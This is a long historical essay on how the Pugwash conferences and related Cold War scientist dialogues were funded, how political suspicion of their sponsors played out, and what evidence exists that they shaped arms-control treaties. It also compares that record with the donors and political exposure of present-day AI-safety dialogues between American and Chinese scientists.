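The Carnegie Corporation stayed, and in April 2025 it announced a $10.2 million nuclear consortium, which Open Nuclear Network's *Reclaiming Relevance* describes as a possible model for how donors could work together. That is less than MacArthur used to give in an average year. Open Nuclear Network doubts that donors will give much more unless they change what they expect the money to achieve. This advice especially suits dialogues, which mostly slow a decline and so will keep disappointing donors who demand transformation.

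### Pugwash after MacArthur

Pugwash lost no grant when MacArthur left, because MacArthur had stopped funding the international organisation long before. The foundation's record for Pugwash in Geneva lists two grants in the 1980s, worth $225,000 in total. MacArthur Foundation's *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* lists nine more between 1991 and 2005, worth $2,875,000. The last grant ran for less than four years.

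Pugwash survived MacArthur's earlier departure partly because Carnegie was already funding it. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *US Pugwash* lists a first grant in 2004, for talks on South Asian security. From 2007 to 2013 Carnegie paid for dialogue and research on the "Greater Middle East", and in 2015 it switched to general support. The listed two-year grants rose from $318,800 in 2007 to a peak of $771,000 in 2017, or almost $390,000 a year.

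Carnegie's later support was less regular. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* lists a long general-support grant in December 2019 and additional money for dialogues on nuclear risks in September 2023. The 2023 grant was $200,000, according to Carnegie's list for that year, which works out to $150,000 a year over its 16 months. By its published dates, it ended in January 2025. The next grant, for two years of general support, came eleven months later.

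Pugwash held its 63rd conference in Hiroshima during that gap, from 1 to 5 November 2025 (British Pugwash, 2025). Deutsche Stiftung Friedensforschung, a German state-backed foundation, gave the German group €7,500 towards it (*63. Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, 2025). MacArthur also returned as a funder in 2025, giving $45,000 for young people to attend a conference in Japan, very probably the same one. MacArthur Foundation's *U.S. Pugwash* lists this as the first grant to the American group in 20 years.

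The Rockefeller Brothers Fund recently gave Pugwash $175,000 for 18 months of general support, according to its *La Fondation Pugwash pour la Science et les Relations Internationales*. Pugwash also thanks the Simons Foundation Canada, Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation, its national groups and private individuals. It thanks a Cyrus Eaton Foundation too, more than sixty years after three Pugwash leaders disowned Eaton in the newspapers.

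Pugwash still relies on a few foundations and on help from its national groups, much as it did in the 1980s. Carnegie is the largest of the donors whose grants are on record. In June 2026 Pugwash announced a new Pugwash-Carnegie Fellow for Science and Security, which suggests Carnegie does not plan to leave soon.

### When the funder is a government

State funding can continue after a subject goes out of fashion. Peace research institutes in cities such as Oslo, Stockholm and Frankfurt kept working after the Cold War, while American university programmes lost their private donors. The usual explanation is that European programmes had steadier funding and more legitimacy at home.

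The United States has had one comparable body, the US Institute of Peace, which Congress founded in 1984. It gave fellowships to doctoral students and later worked on conflicts abroad. According to the institute's *Dialogue Sustained*, it also co-published a history of the Dartmouth Conference with Kettering and invited Russian and American veterans of the conference to a public discussion.

At the end of March 2025 the Trump administration fired most of the institute's staff in a late-night email, even though the institute was legally an independent nonprofit. It received money from Congress, but Evangelista writes that it was not subject to the president's authority. MacArthur's grantees, by comparison, had up to three years to find other donors.

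The administration also ended several foreign-language and area-studies programmes and the Pentagon's Minerva programme, which had funded university research on security. One government can close many programmes within weeks, while a foundation that leaves usually ends only its own grants.

Private donors can sometimes respond to such cuts. In February 2025 MacArthur said it would increase its giving for two years because of the administration's freeze on foreign aid and attempt to freeze federal grants (Fortune, 2025). Palfrey said that "those of us who can do more should do more". His foundation had money for an emergency, but it had left the nuclear field the year before.

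### How exposed are the AI dialogues?

IDAIS shares many of the weaknesses in these cases, including few known donors and Packard grants that last only twelve months. Under the illustrative budget at the start of this history, Packard's $150,000 for 2026 would fund a small secretariat for about ten weeks.

SAIF could protect itself with a reserve. Six months of overheads would come to $380,000 on the same budget, less than Tallinn's single gift in 2024. But donors rarely like their money sitting in a bank account, and a grant tied to particular meetings could not be put into a reserve.

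Unlike the old foundations, an AI donor such as Tallinn is alive and chose the cause himself, so no new president can arrive and drop it. Coefficient Giving is more like MacArthur, because its staff recommend the grants and staff move on. But living donors can lose interest, or money, much faster than a board with an endowment.

The official talks on AI that the American and Chinese governments announced in September 2026 could either discourage or encourage donors to unofficial dialogues. Some may feel that governments have taken over the job. Foundations reached a similar conclusion in the early 1990s, even though nuclear weapons remained. Other donors may see a better chance of being heard. MacArthur's grantees told the evaluators that they lost access to foreign officials as regular diplomacy declined, which suggests that unofficial talks work better alongside official ones than in place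 of them.

For now, the second response seems more reasonable. The two governments have agreed to talk and have proposed an alert system, but they still have to work out what would count as an incident and how to check each other's reports, and scientists can help with both. IDAIS may face a greater danger if a donor ties its support to reaching an international agreement by a fixed date, as MacArthur did. The donor could then declare the work finished if the governments signed one, or call the strategy a failure if they missed the date.

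Organisers could ask for a year's notice in the grant letter. Written promises can fail, as Cornell's endowment shows, but in that case the recipient owed the money and a distant foundation had to remember to collect it. Here the funder would owe the notice, and the dialogue would be unlikely to forget that.

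## When does a sponsor make a dialogue look partisan?

A funder that stays can also harm a dialogue if politicians at home distrust the funder. They may suspect it of disloyalty (favouring the foreign rival) or of partisanship (working for one side in domestic politics). A charge of disloyalty frightens participants more, because government advisers could lose their careers. Partisanship does its damage more slowly, because officials of the favoured party may attend willingly, and the dialogue loses its access to government only when the other party wins an election.

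One sponsor can attract both suspicions. When Khrushchev gave Anne Eaton a bouquet in front of cameras in Paris in May 1960, he made the Eatons look like friends of the Soviet Union. According to Sachse, he also compromised Anne's ambitions as a Democrat in that year's election campaign.

### Fifteen conclusions about Pugwash

In 1961 the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee published a 139-page staff analysis, *Pugwash conferences*. It was out by 18 June, when Eaton complained about it to Russell, Rotblat and others. James Eastland of Mississippi chaired the subcommittee, but Thomas Dodd of Connecticut led the public attack. Dodd had appeared on television in Cleveland, Eaton's home city, the night before Eaton wrote. According to the summary of Eaton's letter in BRACERS's *Record Detail for 117528*, Dodd called the Soviet scientists "political tools of an international conspiracy" and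 said they deceived the Americans they met.

The Federation of American Scientists printed the staff's fifteen conclusions in its newsletter. In the fourth, the staff wrote that the conferences were "made possible through the financial support of Cyrus S. Eaton", whom they accused of "strong and unconcealed sympathy for Soviet policies". In another, they accused some unnamed sponsors and founders of sustained hostility to the United States. They also noted that the Soviet government had honoured Eaton.

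The staff were right that Eaton had paid for most of the early meetings, and he had never hidden his opinions. But their fifteen conclusions include no example of his money changing what a scientist said. By a rough count, only four concern the discussions. The rest are about who started the conferences, who chose the Soviet delegates, how favorably the communist press covered the meetings and how little the Americans understood about communism. The staff conceded that one complaint about the discussions, that the Soviets had pressed for unanimity, might not apply to the Moscow conference of 1960. They also complained of a "veil of secrecy", because the full proceedings had gone to Khrushchev but not to the public. The scientists had also sent them to other heads of government. Because the meetings were closed, outsiders had to judge Pugwash largely by who paid for it, who attended and who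 praised it.

Dodd and Eastland's charge of disloyalty had little to do with party. Both men were Democrats, as was the new president, John F. Kennedy.

Eaton's complaint also came late, about nine months after the American scientists had disowned him in the newspapers. Dodd kept going despite their break with Eaton. In a Senate speech on 8 August 1961, which Eaton quoted to Russell in a letter catalogued as BRACERS's *Record Detail for 117535*, Dodd wanted Western delegates "armed with the basic facts" about communist attempts to shape the conferences. That is milder than the staff's conclusions, since it assumes that Westerners would continue to attend. The staff reviewed Soviet attempts to influence the conferences again in the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee's *Pugwash Conferences Revisited* (1964). By then the American group was living on small foundation grants, which met the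 objection to Eaton, but most of the subcommittee's objections had never been about him.

The American scientists seem to have understood this. At the emergency meeting in London in September 1960, Jerome Wiesner also wanted the chemist and Nobel laureate Linus Pauling to stay away from Moscow, according to Sachse. Pauling was not a sponsor, but he was in trouble with Dodd's subcommittee for refusing to name people who had campaigned with him, and Wiesner expected his presence to bring bad publicity.

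### Was foundation money any safer?

Foundation money was safer than Eaton's in one important respect. The Ford Foundation had no friendship with Khrushchev for reporters to write about, and the Americans in SADS, the foundation's small forum, could brief officials in Washington without embarrassing them.

Ford's support gave the scientists less protection against people who disliked arms control itself. Frank Long, the Cornell chemist who took part in SADS, was a candidate to direct the National Science Foundation in the late 1960s. Evangelista recounts that President Nixon rejected him on learning that he opposed missile defences. Ford's support did not cause the rejection, but it did not help him either. Even government money did not prevent suspicion. When Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961, it required the FBI to investigate the loyalty of everyone the agency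 would pay, including consultants and contractors, before they started work.

Critics also kept using Eaton against Pugwash long after he had stopped paying for it. In 1981 the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly warned that Pugwash would try to talk President Reagan into new arms negotiations, and she described Eaton as the conferences' godfather and a Soviet apologist. Eaton had died two years earlier, and the last conference he paid for in full was in 1959. Schlafly dated the first conference to 1954 instead of 1957, and she mentioned none of the foundations that had since supported the American group.

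Most of Schlafly's column was about the Democrats. She argued that Wiesner and others had gone from the Moscow conference into the Kennedy administration and designed a policy of one-sided disarmament, which Robert McNamara then carried out as defence secretary. She even read President Eisenhower's farewell warning about a "scientific-technological elite" as a warning about Pugwash, though he had not mentioned it. Wiesner did go from Moscow to the White House, but the rest of her case depended on treating arms control as surrender. In 1961 two Democratic senators had suspected Pugwash of serving Moscow. Twenty years later, Schlafly suspected it of serving both Moscow and the Democratic Party.

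The new suspicion had some basis in the donors' politics. Evangelista writes that most of the big private foundations supporting university research on peace and security have been on the left-liberal side of American politics, favouring arms control and international cooperation. He names the conservative Smith Richardson Foundation and the libertarian Koch foundations as the main exceptions, and neither appears among the known donors to Pugwash or SADS.

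Some of the people MacArthur supported in the 1980s were also activists. Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois organised a national boycott of Reagan's missile-defence programme, and by 1987 more than half the physicists in the country's twenty leading departments had pledged not to work on it. The boycotters' objections were technical and strategic, since they thought the system would not work and would make war more likely. But MacArthur was paying for research by opponents of the president's favourite programme, and also for a seismic project with the Soviet Academy, so a Republican official could understandably have thought that it had taken a side.

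The same foundations looked cautious to people further left. Evangelista calls arms control "a conservative alternative to nuclear disarmament", since the agreements of the 1970s let both countries keep building thousands of warheads. So "left-liberal" describes the funders' position relative to Reagan, and the label would have surprised many in the disarmament movement.

When the Americans in Pugwash exchanged Eaton's money for foundation grants, they gained standing in Washington but gave critics in Moscow a better argument. In *Article Review Forum No. 852*, which introduces and reviews a collection on Pugwash, Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019) note that American critics called Pugwash a communist front, while Soviet hawks thought it served Western imperialism. In September 1972 Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet group, was still writing a report to justify continued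 state support. Eaton's money had helped Pugwash in Moscow because Soviet leaders regarded him as a friend. Money from Ford, which had also been passing CIA funds to other organisations, did not help there.

### The charges against AI donors

In September 2026 several Trump administration officials began attacking effective altruism, a movement with ties to most of the leading AI safety donors. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. His under secretary for research, Emil Michael, called its ideology "dangerous".

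Critics have singled out Dustin Moskovitz, whose money very probably paid for Coefficient Giving's grants to SAIF. Fox News called him a Democratic megadonor and reported critics' claims that his network was running a coordinated campaign of AI "doomerism" (Mizell 2026, *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*). *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang 2026), an investigation for the conservative Stanford Review, describes a network of political action committees, charities, research groups and advocates, and alleges a premeditated effort to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown.

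The best evidence for partisanship is the donors' own political giving. *The $43 Billion Machine*, published by the conservative advocacy group Bull Moose Project, puts this giving at more than $611 million, with 99.8 per cent going to Democrats. The total depends on whom one counts, and the group counted broadly, including investors, board members and employees. Moskovitz accounts for $135 million of it, and he clearly gives to one party, whatever the exact figure. Forlini also cites a 2024 survey in which 70 per cent of effective altruists described themselves as left-leaning.

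How a donor votes does not show what its grants support. The Bull Moose Project credits Coefficient Giving with $3.9 billion in grants, and the two to SAIF make up about one dollar in every 3,300. Showing that this money made IDAIS a Democratic project would take evidence about the meetings themselves, and neither the political donations nor the survey provides any.

Forlini argues instead that opponents of regulation use culture-war language about effective altruism to discredit a much broader anxiety about AI before it turns into laws. She cites a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. That is too many people for the belief to be confined to one party, even if the people who pay to promote it may be partisan.

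Other critics think the donors serve a company rather than a party. Crozier (2026) argues this in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, published in the Washington Examiner, a conservative paper. The donors' early stakes in Anthropic lend the argument some support. The Examiner has also scrutinized Coefficient Giving under its old name, Open Philanthropy. The Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* covers the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. Georgetown kept paying Ben Buchanan, a CSET researcher, while he worked for the Biden administration.

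The documents show that the government reimbursed Georgetown every month for Buchanan's salary and benefits, an ordinary arrangement for borrowed staff, although it can sound as if a donor had bought a place in government. Open Philanthropy had funded the institute where he built his career, which is a slower and more familiar kind of influence, much like Ford's at Harvard.

The Washington Examiner also covered a second IDAIS donor's funding of journalism. *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reports that the Tarbell Center, which pays the salaries of reporters it places at outlets such as Bloomberg and Time, takes money from both Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Jaan Tallinn's gift to IDAIS came through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

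These accusers contradict one another. Wang says the donors are financing a campaign to slow AI down, while Holly Elmore of PauseAI US accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to finance one in order to protect Anthropic. On the left, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues in the New Republic article *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that Silicon Valley's rich took up the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted. Being called a Democrat by the right and an oligarch by the left doesn't necessarily make a donor neutral, but a dialogue would struggle to satisfy both sets of critics by changing its agenda.

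### Who gets accused of helping China?

Most accusations of helping China have been directed at other people. Jason Smith, the Republican chairman of the House Ways and Means Committee, told NOTUS that his committee had traced Chinese money to American nonprofits that organise protests against data centres (*Republicans Are Investigating Anti-Data-Center Nonprofits Over Their China Ties*). He wanted the Treasury to end their tax exemptions. His main targets were three left-wing groups funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American former technology executive who lives in Shanghai.

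Smith's committee sent the three groups letters in May 2026 asking about their links to Singham and foreign governments, and he has threatened subpoenas. The groups' lawyers called the inquiry a political attack on free speech. The House Ways and Means Committee (2026) called that claim "unfounded" and replied that Congress has broad powers to investigate. In June a source told the Washington Examiner that a grand jury was also looking into Singham's funding of activism (Crozier, 2026, *China-based Marxist funding activism now under DOJ investigation*).

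There is strong evidence that Singham funds these groups, one of which has said so publicly, but only weak evidence that he or Beijing created the opposition to data centres. Roughly seven in ten Americans oppose having one built near them, according to a Gallup poll that NOTUS cites, and they have reason to worry about their electricity bills. Lindsay Owens, who runs a left-leaning think tank, called Smith's explanation a conspiracy theory. Ryan Fedasiuk of the right-leaning American Enterprise Institute, who wants the data centres built, warned that pretending "AI anxiety is fake" was the surest way to fail.

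Six House members asked the Justice Department in July to investigate foreign-linked groups that try to influence AI policy. In their letter, released by Rep. Gooden's office (2026), they named Singham's network but no AI safety donor. They cited an OpenAI post about influence operations linked to China but relied most on a May report by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for American leadership in computing.

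The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) comes closest to attacking a scientist dialogue. In late April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders brought four speakers to the Capitol for a public panel on whether AI endangers human survival. Two were Chinese. Zeng Yi heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, and Xue Lan is a professor at Tsinghua University who also advises China's State Council. Xue called the idea of an AI race between the United States and China inaccurate and proposed "safe zones" for cooperation on safety.

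The institute describes the panel as the culmination of a foreign influence campaign. Its evidence is that both men hold official or semi-official posts and have often written for Chinese state media or appeared on it, and that Sanders had proposed a moratorium on new data centres a month earlier. The posts and articles are real, but the institute doesn't show that anyone in Beijing arranged or paid for the panel. A Chinese expert with no connection to the government would also be much less useful to talk to.

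None of the charges described here is aimed at IDAIS, which has probably benefited from meeting in private and from not backing a bill in Congress. But critics could easily make the argument against Sanders's panel about IDAIS too, because it has had three Chinese partners with public or government support and its scientists have presented their proposals to senior officials in Beijing. A hostile congressional staffer could also apply most of Dodd's fifteen conclusions to IDAIS.

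The legal risk for American participants may also have grown. *Feds Think AI Critics Are Foreign Agents* (Klippenstein, 2026) reports that in September the Justice Department warned that anyone who furthers a foreign power's goals in public activity must notify the government. Klippenstein is a fierce critic of the policy, and the law on foreign agents applies to people who act at a foreign power's request or under its direction. Scientists who sign a joint statement with Chinese colleagues don't normally fit that description, but some might decide not to sign rather than hire a lawyer to check whether the law applies to them.

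The American government is now discussing AI safety with China too, which makes it harder for officials to accuse American scientists of disloyalty for talking to Chinese scientists. Smith addressed his appeal about tax exemptions to Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, who was discussing AI safety with China's vice-premier a few months later.

Outsiders know much less about how Chinese officials see the American donors. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, officials "expressed enthusiasm" for the scientists' statement, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. But this is the organisers' account, and polite hosts are likely to praise a statement their guests have just presented. A suspicious official could ask why early investors in an American AI company are paying for Chinese scientists to discuss limits on AI. Soviet hawks asked similar questions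 about Pugwash, even though its American donors had far less at stake.

### Would other sponsors help?

An obvious answer to a charge of partisanship is to find donors from both sides. In 2019 foundations linked to George Soros, a liberal financier, and the Kochs jointly funded the Quincy Institute for Responsible Statecraft, a Washington think tank that opposes America's long wars. Soros and the Kochs disagree about most domestic questions, so it is hard to call the institute a branch of either party.

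Funding from both a Koch and a Soros has not protected the Quincy Institute from the suspicion that it is soft on Moscow. Evangelista writes that many Quincy scholars oppose American military aid to Ukraine and want negotiations with Russia instead, which some people would call surrender. Joint funding also helped the institute look nonpartisan only because both donors already wanted the same foreign policy.

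A similar pairing on AI is imaginable. Sanders and Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist, both warned about the technology at a Washington conference in September 2026, according to AFP's *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare US left-right alignment* (2026). The conference was hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks. But Bannon is also one of the Chinese government's loudest American critics. A conservative donor who shares his fears about AI might pay for a campaign at home but refuse to pay for a meeting in Shanghai. SAIF would need a conservative donor who worries about AI and also thinks talking to China is worthwhile, and there are probably fewer such people than before September's attacks.

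Well-connected participants and hosts give a dialogue access, but they protect it politically only while their connections are popular. Evangelista and colleagues explain that American Pugwash scientists at times stayed close to the White House partly to raise their standing with foreign colleagues. Schlafly treated Wiesner's White House job as proof that Pugwash had captured American policy, and the Bitcoin Policy Institute treated Xue's advisory post the same way. An organiser can reduce this danger by briefing officials and legislators of both parties before each meeting, so that they can't later claim to have uncovered it. The Dartmouth organisers briefed the State Department before their meetings.

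A country's neutrality may offer little protection once a person is under suspicion. Hans Thirring, an Austrian physicist with ties to the Social Democrats, helped secure the public money for the 1958 conference in Austria. In May 1958, according to Sachse, Eaton complained to Rotblat that American agencies were spreading false stories that Thirring was a Soviet agent. Eaton was hardly an impartial witness about the FBI.

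Funding from a neutral country may even count against a dialogue in American politics. The Bitcoin Policy Institute lists the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss and the Geneva-based Oak Foundation alongside Singham as sources of foreign influence, though it accuses Wyss and Oak mainly of funding American advocacy groups. By that standard, Tallinn, an Estonian billionaire, could be listed too. A neutral government that hosts a meeting in its own country, as Singapore could, is in a stronger position than a neutral donor who sends money to an American charity.

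Disclosure doesn't prevent attacks either, and it makes them easier to write, because critics can build long chains of links from published records. The Bitcoin Policy Institute drew much of its case from tax filings and foundations' own grant lists, and acknowledges that "none of this is hidden". One of its best examples is a $1,255,000 grant that Wyss's foundation published in 2024. The recipient was the charitable arm of a group that later joined more than 230 organisations in signing a letter supporting a moratorium on data centres.

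Readers can also use the public record to check the chain and see that one grant among more than 230 signatories proves very little. If the donor were undisclosed, they couldn't check anything, and critics could object to the concealment itself. The known grants to IDAIS are already on the donors' websites, where a hostile researcher can easily find them. If SAIF keeps a complete list on its own site, critics can still object to the names but can't claim to have uncovered them.

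## Is there evidence that the money changed anything?

A sponsor who puts up with such attacks presumably thinks the meetings are worth it, which assumes both that the talks affected what governments did and that without this sponsor's money the talks would have gone worse or not happened at all. Either claim can be true without the other. Eaton's money very probably made the first Pugwash conference possible, but that does not show that the conference influenced anyone. If scientists had won over two governments at a meeting that Austria would have paid for anyway, a private donor could take no credit for the result.

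### The review that Open Philanthropy paid for

In 2019 Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, published its conclusions from a review of historians' work on Pugwash. The historian Paul Rubinson wrote the review, which Open Philanthropy had funded through a grant to the Urban Institute, a Washington research organisation. Karnofsky thought the review made "a fairly strong case" that the conferences had influenced international politics, and that they had always struggled for money and got most of it from philanthropists.

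The historians in the review mainly connect Pugwash with the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned all nuclear tests except those underground, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted defences against nuclear missiles. In both cases Rubinson cites people closely involved in the negotiations who gave Pugwash direct credit.

Karnofsky called this an "impressive potential case of impact for philanthropy", given how little money the organisation needed. But he acknowledged that he had read a survey of other people's research, not a detailed case study. The abstract of Rubinson's *Pugwash literature review* (2019) lists some reasons for caution: the meetings were private, the organisation was complicated, and it left no central archive.

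Pugwash's money troubles are weaker evidence than they seem that donors were essential. They show that an extra gift would have been useful, but the American group kept going for years on about half the money it wanted, so a smaller budget did not stop the conferences.

Karnofsky also doubted that such a series would still struggle to raise $500,000 a year, which made him suspect that the opportunity had passed. SAIF, which runs IDAIS, has since raised at least $2.1 million. However, more than half of that came through Karnofsky's former organisation, so it is weak evidence of how easily the scientists could have found the money elsewhere.

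The grants to SAIF may have applied the lesson of the Pugwash review, but neither the review nor the stated purpose of the grants connects the two. Karnofsky wrote the review four years before SAIF began, and the grants' stated purpose is only work on AI policy. The staff who recommended the grants may well have known the review.

### How an argument about missile defence travelled

ABM systems are meant to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. In the early 1960s a group of American scientists came to believe that these systems would make both superpowers less safe. The cheapest answer to a rival's defences is to build more warheads, so defences would speed up the arms race. They would also make a crisis more dangerous by giving each side a reason to strike first, since it could destroy many of the other's missiles and hope to stop the few fired back. In the 1972 treaty the two countries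 limited themselves to two ABM sites each, and in 1974 they cut this to one.

The argument that Pugwash influenced the treaty has four steps. American scientists worked out the case for limits, they convinced leading Soviet scientists, those scientists convinced Soviet leaders, and the leaders accepted limits they would otherwise have refused. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) is the fullest version of this argument. The book's reviewer in *Physics Today* credited him with "a powerful argument" that movements like Pugwash could influence even a totalitarian Soviet government. Few people doubt the first step, but the evidence weakens with each later one.

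The Americans raised the subject in January 1964 at the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India. Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet Pugwash group, was deeply sceptical. By the end of the year, after smaller meetings that included the first session of SADS, he had become more sympathetic, according to two Americans who met him before and after. Von Hippel writes that Millionshchikov and the physicist Lev Artsimovich later helped persuade their government.

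One document complicates this account. SADS met in Moscow from 28 to 30 December 1967, after three years with little contact. The confidential American record is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*. Three and a half weeks before the meeting, officials in Washington briefed the American scientists. The US government had already proposed official arms talks and was waiting for an answer. Most of those preparing for the trip thought the best result would be to get the Soviets to accept the proposal, according to *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967).

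The Soviet hosts themselves put "reducing" ABM systems and "keeping them thin" on the agenda, which was a change from 1964. Millionshchikov recalled hearing the MIT engineer Jack Ruina argue for a ban on defences that year, and said the Soviet side had not even thought the idea worth analysing. Defending one's own cities seemed obviously right to people who remembered the Second World War.

But Millionshchikov noted with satisfaction that the Americans had changed their own position, and did not say that they had persuaded him. In 1964 they had wanted to restrict only defences, but now they were willing to discuss offensive and defensive weapons together, as the Soviet government had always demanded. The historian Vladimir Khvostov also contrasted the new American position with what he had heard at Udaipur. The two governments eventually negotiated about both kinds of weapon, so the Soviet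 scientists had influenced the Americans too, or at least had waited for them to change their minds.

Other Soviet participants had changed their views less. Aleksandr Shchukin, a general and deputy head of the commission that oversaw Soviet weapons production, still defended ABM systems as perfectly moral. He compared a "thin" system to a cobweb, since it would stop nothing. Millionshchikov was not ready to take the Americans' questions to his leaders. He said they would examine him "as if he were a student" and that he did not yet have the answers. The Americans were also in an awkward position, because their government had just decided to build a thin ABM system against the advice of Ruina and Jerome Wiesner, who were both at the meeting.

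The best evidence that the discussion reached the Soviet government is a list of the officials who sat silently at the back of the room. The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* lists among them a first deputy defence minister, the General Staff officer responsible for arms control, another senior official of the weapons commission and a member of the Foreign Ministry's staff. Some of them came and went, and nobody knows what they reported. But because they heard the argument themselves, there is no need to assume that a scientist relayed it to them.

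Vietnam took up all of the second day and part of the third. The meeting ended with an agreed list of questions for further study, starting with how to limit ABM systems. In August 1968 the two governments were about to announce formal arms talks when the Soviet Union and its allies invaded Czechoslovakia. The talks began late in 1969.

### Other ways to reach the same treaty

Soviet leaders could have heard the argument against missile defences from US officials rather than scientists. On 16 January 1964, the same month as the Udaipur conference, William Foster of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency made that argument to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. According to PIR Center (2021), a Russian research organisation, Foster thought both countries could give up major anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which he expected to cost at least $15 billion to $20 billion. The initial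 Soviet response was that "defense is moral and offense is immoral". PIR Center writes that American reasoning reached the leadership "in the long run", but does not specify who conveyed it.

President Johnson also pressed Moscow for an agreement during his last two years in office. The U.S. State Department attributes the delay to Soviet leaders, who linked the talks to settlements in Vietnam and the Middle East. This fits Millionshchikov's repeated statements at the House of Scientists in December 1967 that the Vietnam War was destroying the trust an agreement would need. On this reading, Soviet leaders delayed because they wanted better political conditions, rather than because they needed a better argument for an agreement.

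The political scientist Emanuel Adler gives much of the credit to the American experts and less to their meetings with Soviet scientists. In *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), he argues that a national community of specialists developed the idea of arms control and that the US government adopted it as the basis for negotiations. In his account, the idea then spread to the Soviet Union and ended up in the ABM Treaty. If he is right, a foundation that wanted the treaty might have done as much good by paying for seminars in Cambridge, Massachusetts, as by paying for flights to Moscow. Adler was not entirely an outsider to this community, since some of his research money came from the Harvard centre that Paul Doty had built with Ford's grant.

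Both governments also had reasons to pursue arms control that did not come from scientists. Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, lists the rough equality of the two arsenals, the cost of the arms race and, especially on the Soviet side, the memory of the Second World War. Soviet leaders may also have decided that their ABM technology did not work. If so, they gave up very little by signing, and might have signed even if they rejected the Americans' theory. It is unclear from the surviving evidence how optimistic they still were about the technology.

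The treaty had competitive uses too. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) points out that states often negotiate over arms to gain an advantage and not only to cooperate. According to the National Security Archive, the Nixon administration valued the ABM Treaty as a check on the Soviet strategic threat. Henry Kissinger, by then national security adviser, explained this to Congress in June 1972. He had been one of the seven Americans at the SADS meeting in December 1967, though the record shows him talking mostly about Vietnam.

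The scientists very probably made the argument familiar in Moscow earlier than it would otherwise have been, and to people Soviet leaders trusted. That may have made the leaders readier to accept an agreement once they had other reasons to want one. It is much harder to show that they would have refused without Pugwash and SADS.

### The test ban and the Gorbachev years

Two senior Soviet scientists disagreed about whether Pugwash had led to the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty. In a report of September 1972, Millionshchikov listed it among six agreements that he thought had come out of Pugwash proposals, along with the ABM Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But he was asking his government to keep supporting Pugwash, so he had good reason to credit it generously. The geochemist Aleksandr Vinogradov, who was not asking for anything, complained at the 1967 meeting that governments had not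 carried out a single Pugwash proposal. He gave the complete test ban as an example, so he evidently did not count the partial ban of 1963.

Governments also had their own scientific channel on nuclear testing. In the summer of 1958, British, American and Soviet scientists met officially in Geneva and agreed on a system of monitoring stations. According to von Hippel, the official negotiations that followed broke down in 1960 and resumed under Kennedy. Crediting Pugwash with the treaty therefore requires separating its influence from that of the Geneva experts, some of whom moved in the same circles.

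Even where the scientists had influence, not everyone in Pugwash liked the direction. The argument against missile defences assumed that each side would keep enough warheads to destroy the other. In Evangelista and colleagues, the historian John Krige points to Japanese Pugwash members who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and objected that the Americans and Soviets had made deterrence their starting point. The number of Soviet warheads kept rising fast after the ABM Treaty was signed in 1972. A donor who shared the Japanese members' view could believe that Pugwash had shaped the treaty and still regret paying for it.

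The evidence is somewhat better for the 1980s, because some of it comes from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. He told Joseph Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views on nuclear weapons, according to the review that Karnofsky summarised. Gorbachev's advisers included Evgeny Velikhov and Georgi Arbatov. Arbatov had attended the December 1967 meeting, when he ran a new institute for the study of the United States, so Ford's grant may have had some of its effect twenty years later.

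Von Hippel gives two examples from the same period. Velikhov's committee of scientists showed that the Soviet Union could defeat Reagan's proposed space-based defences with much cheaper countermeasures, which helped persuade Gorbachev not to build a rival system. The second example began with a group of West Europeans, who developed the idea over several years of Pugwash workshops that armies should first get rid of offensive weapons such as tanks. They explained it to Gorbachev's advisers in Moscow in 1987 and then, with von Hippel, in a letter to Gorbachev. Late in 1988 Gorbachev decided to eliminate 5,000 tanks from Soviet forces in Eastern Europe, about half the total there, and another 5,000 from the western Soviet Union.

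Von Hippel took part in much of this and says only that the ideas "probably helped". He also admits that the committee's direct effect on the American debate about missile defence was negligible, which makes his claim about Moscow more credible. Gorbachev had strong economic reasons to cut his army, but the scientists' influence may explain why he started with tanks.

### Would somebody else have paid?

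Private money was hardest to replace at the beginning, when the organisers had asked elsewhere and received only small contributions or refusals. Once Austria and the Soviet Academy had hosted conferences, the scientists had at least some public sponsors.

The American government was not a realistic substitute for private funders in the early 1960s. According to Evangelista and colleagues, the State Department forbade advisers to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency to pursue separate contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash. By late 1967 officials were glad that Doty's group was going to Moscow, but Under Secretary of State Foy Kohler still preferred that the scientists have no formal link with the American embassy. If they needed an interpreter, they were to find one elsewhere. Given this reluctance, the government was unlikely to pay for the trip, so Ford's money was probably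 necessary for a meeting of this kind.

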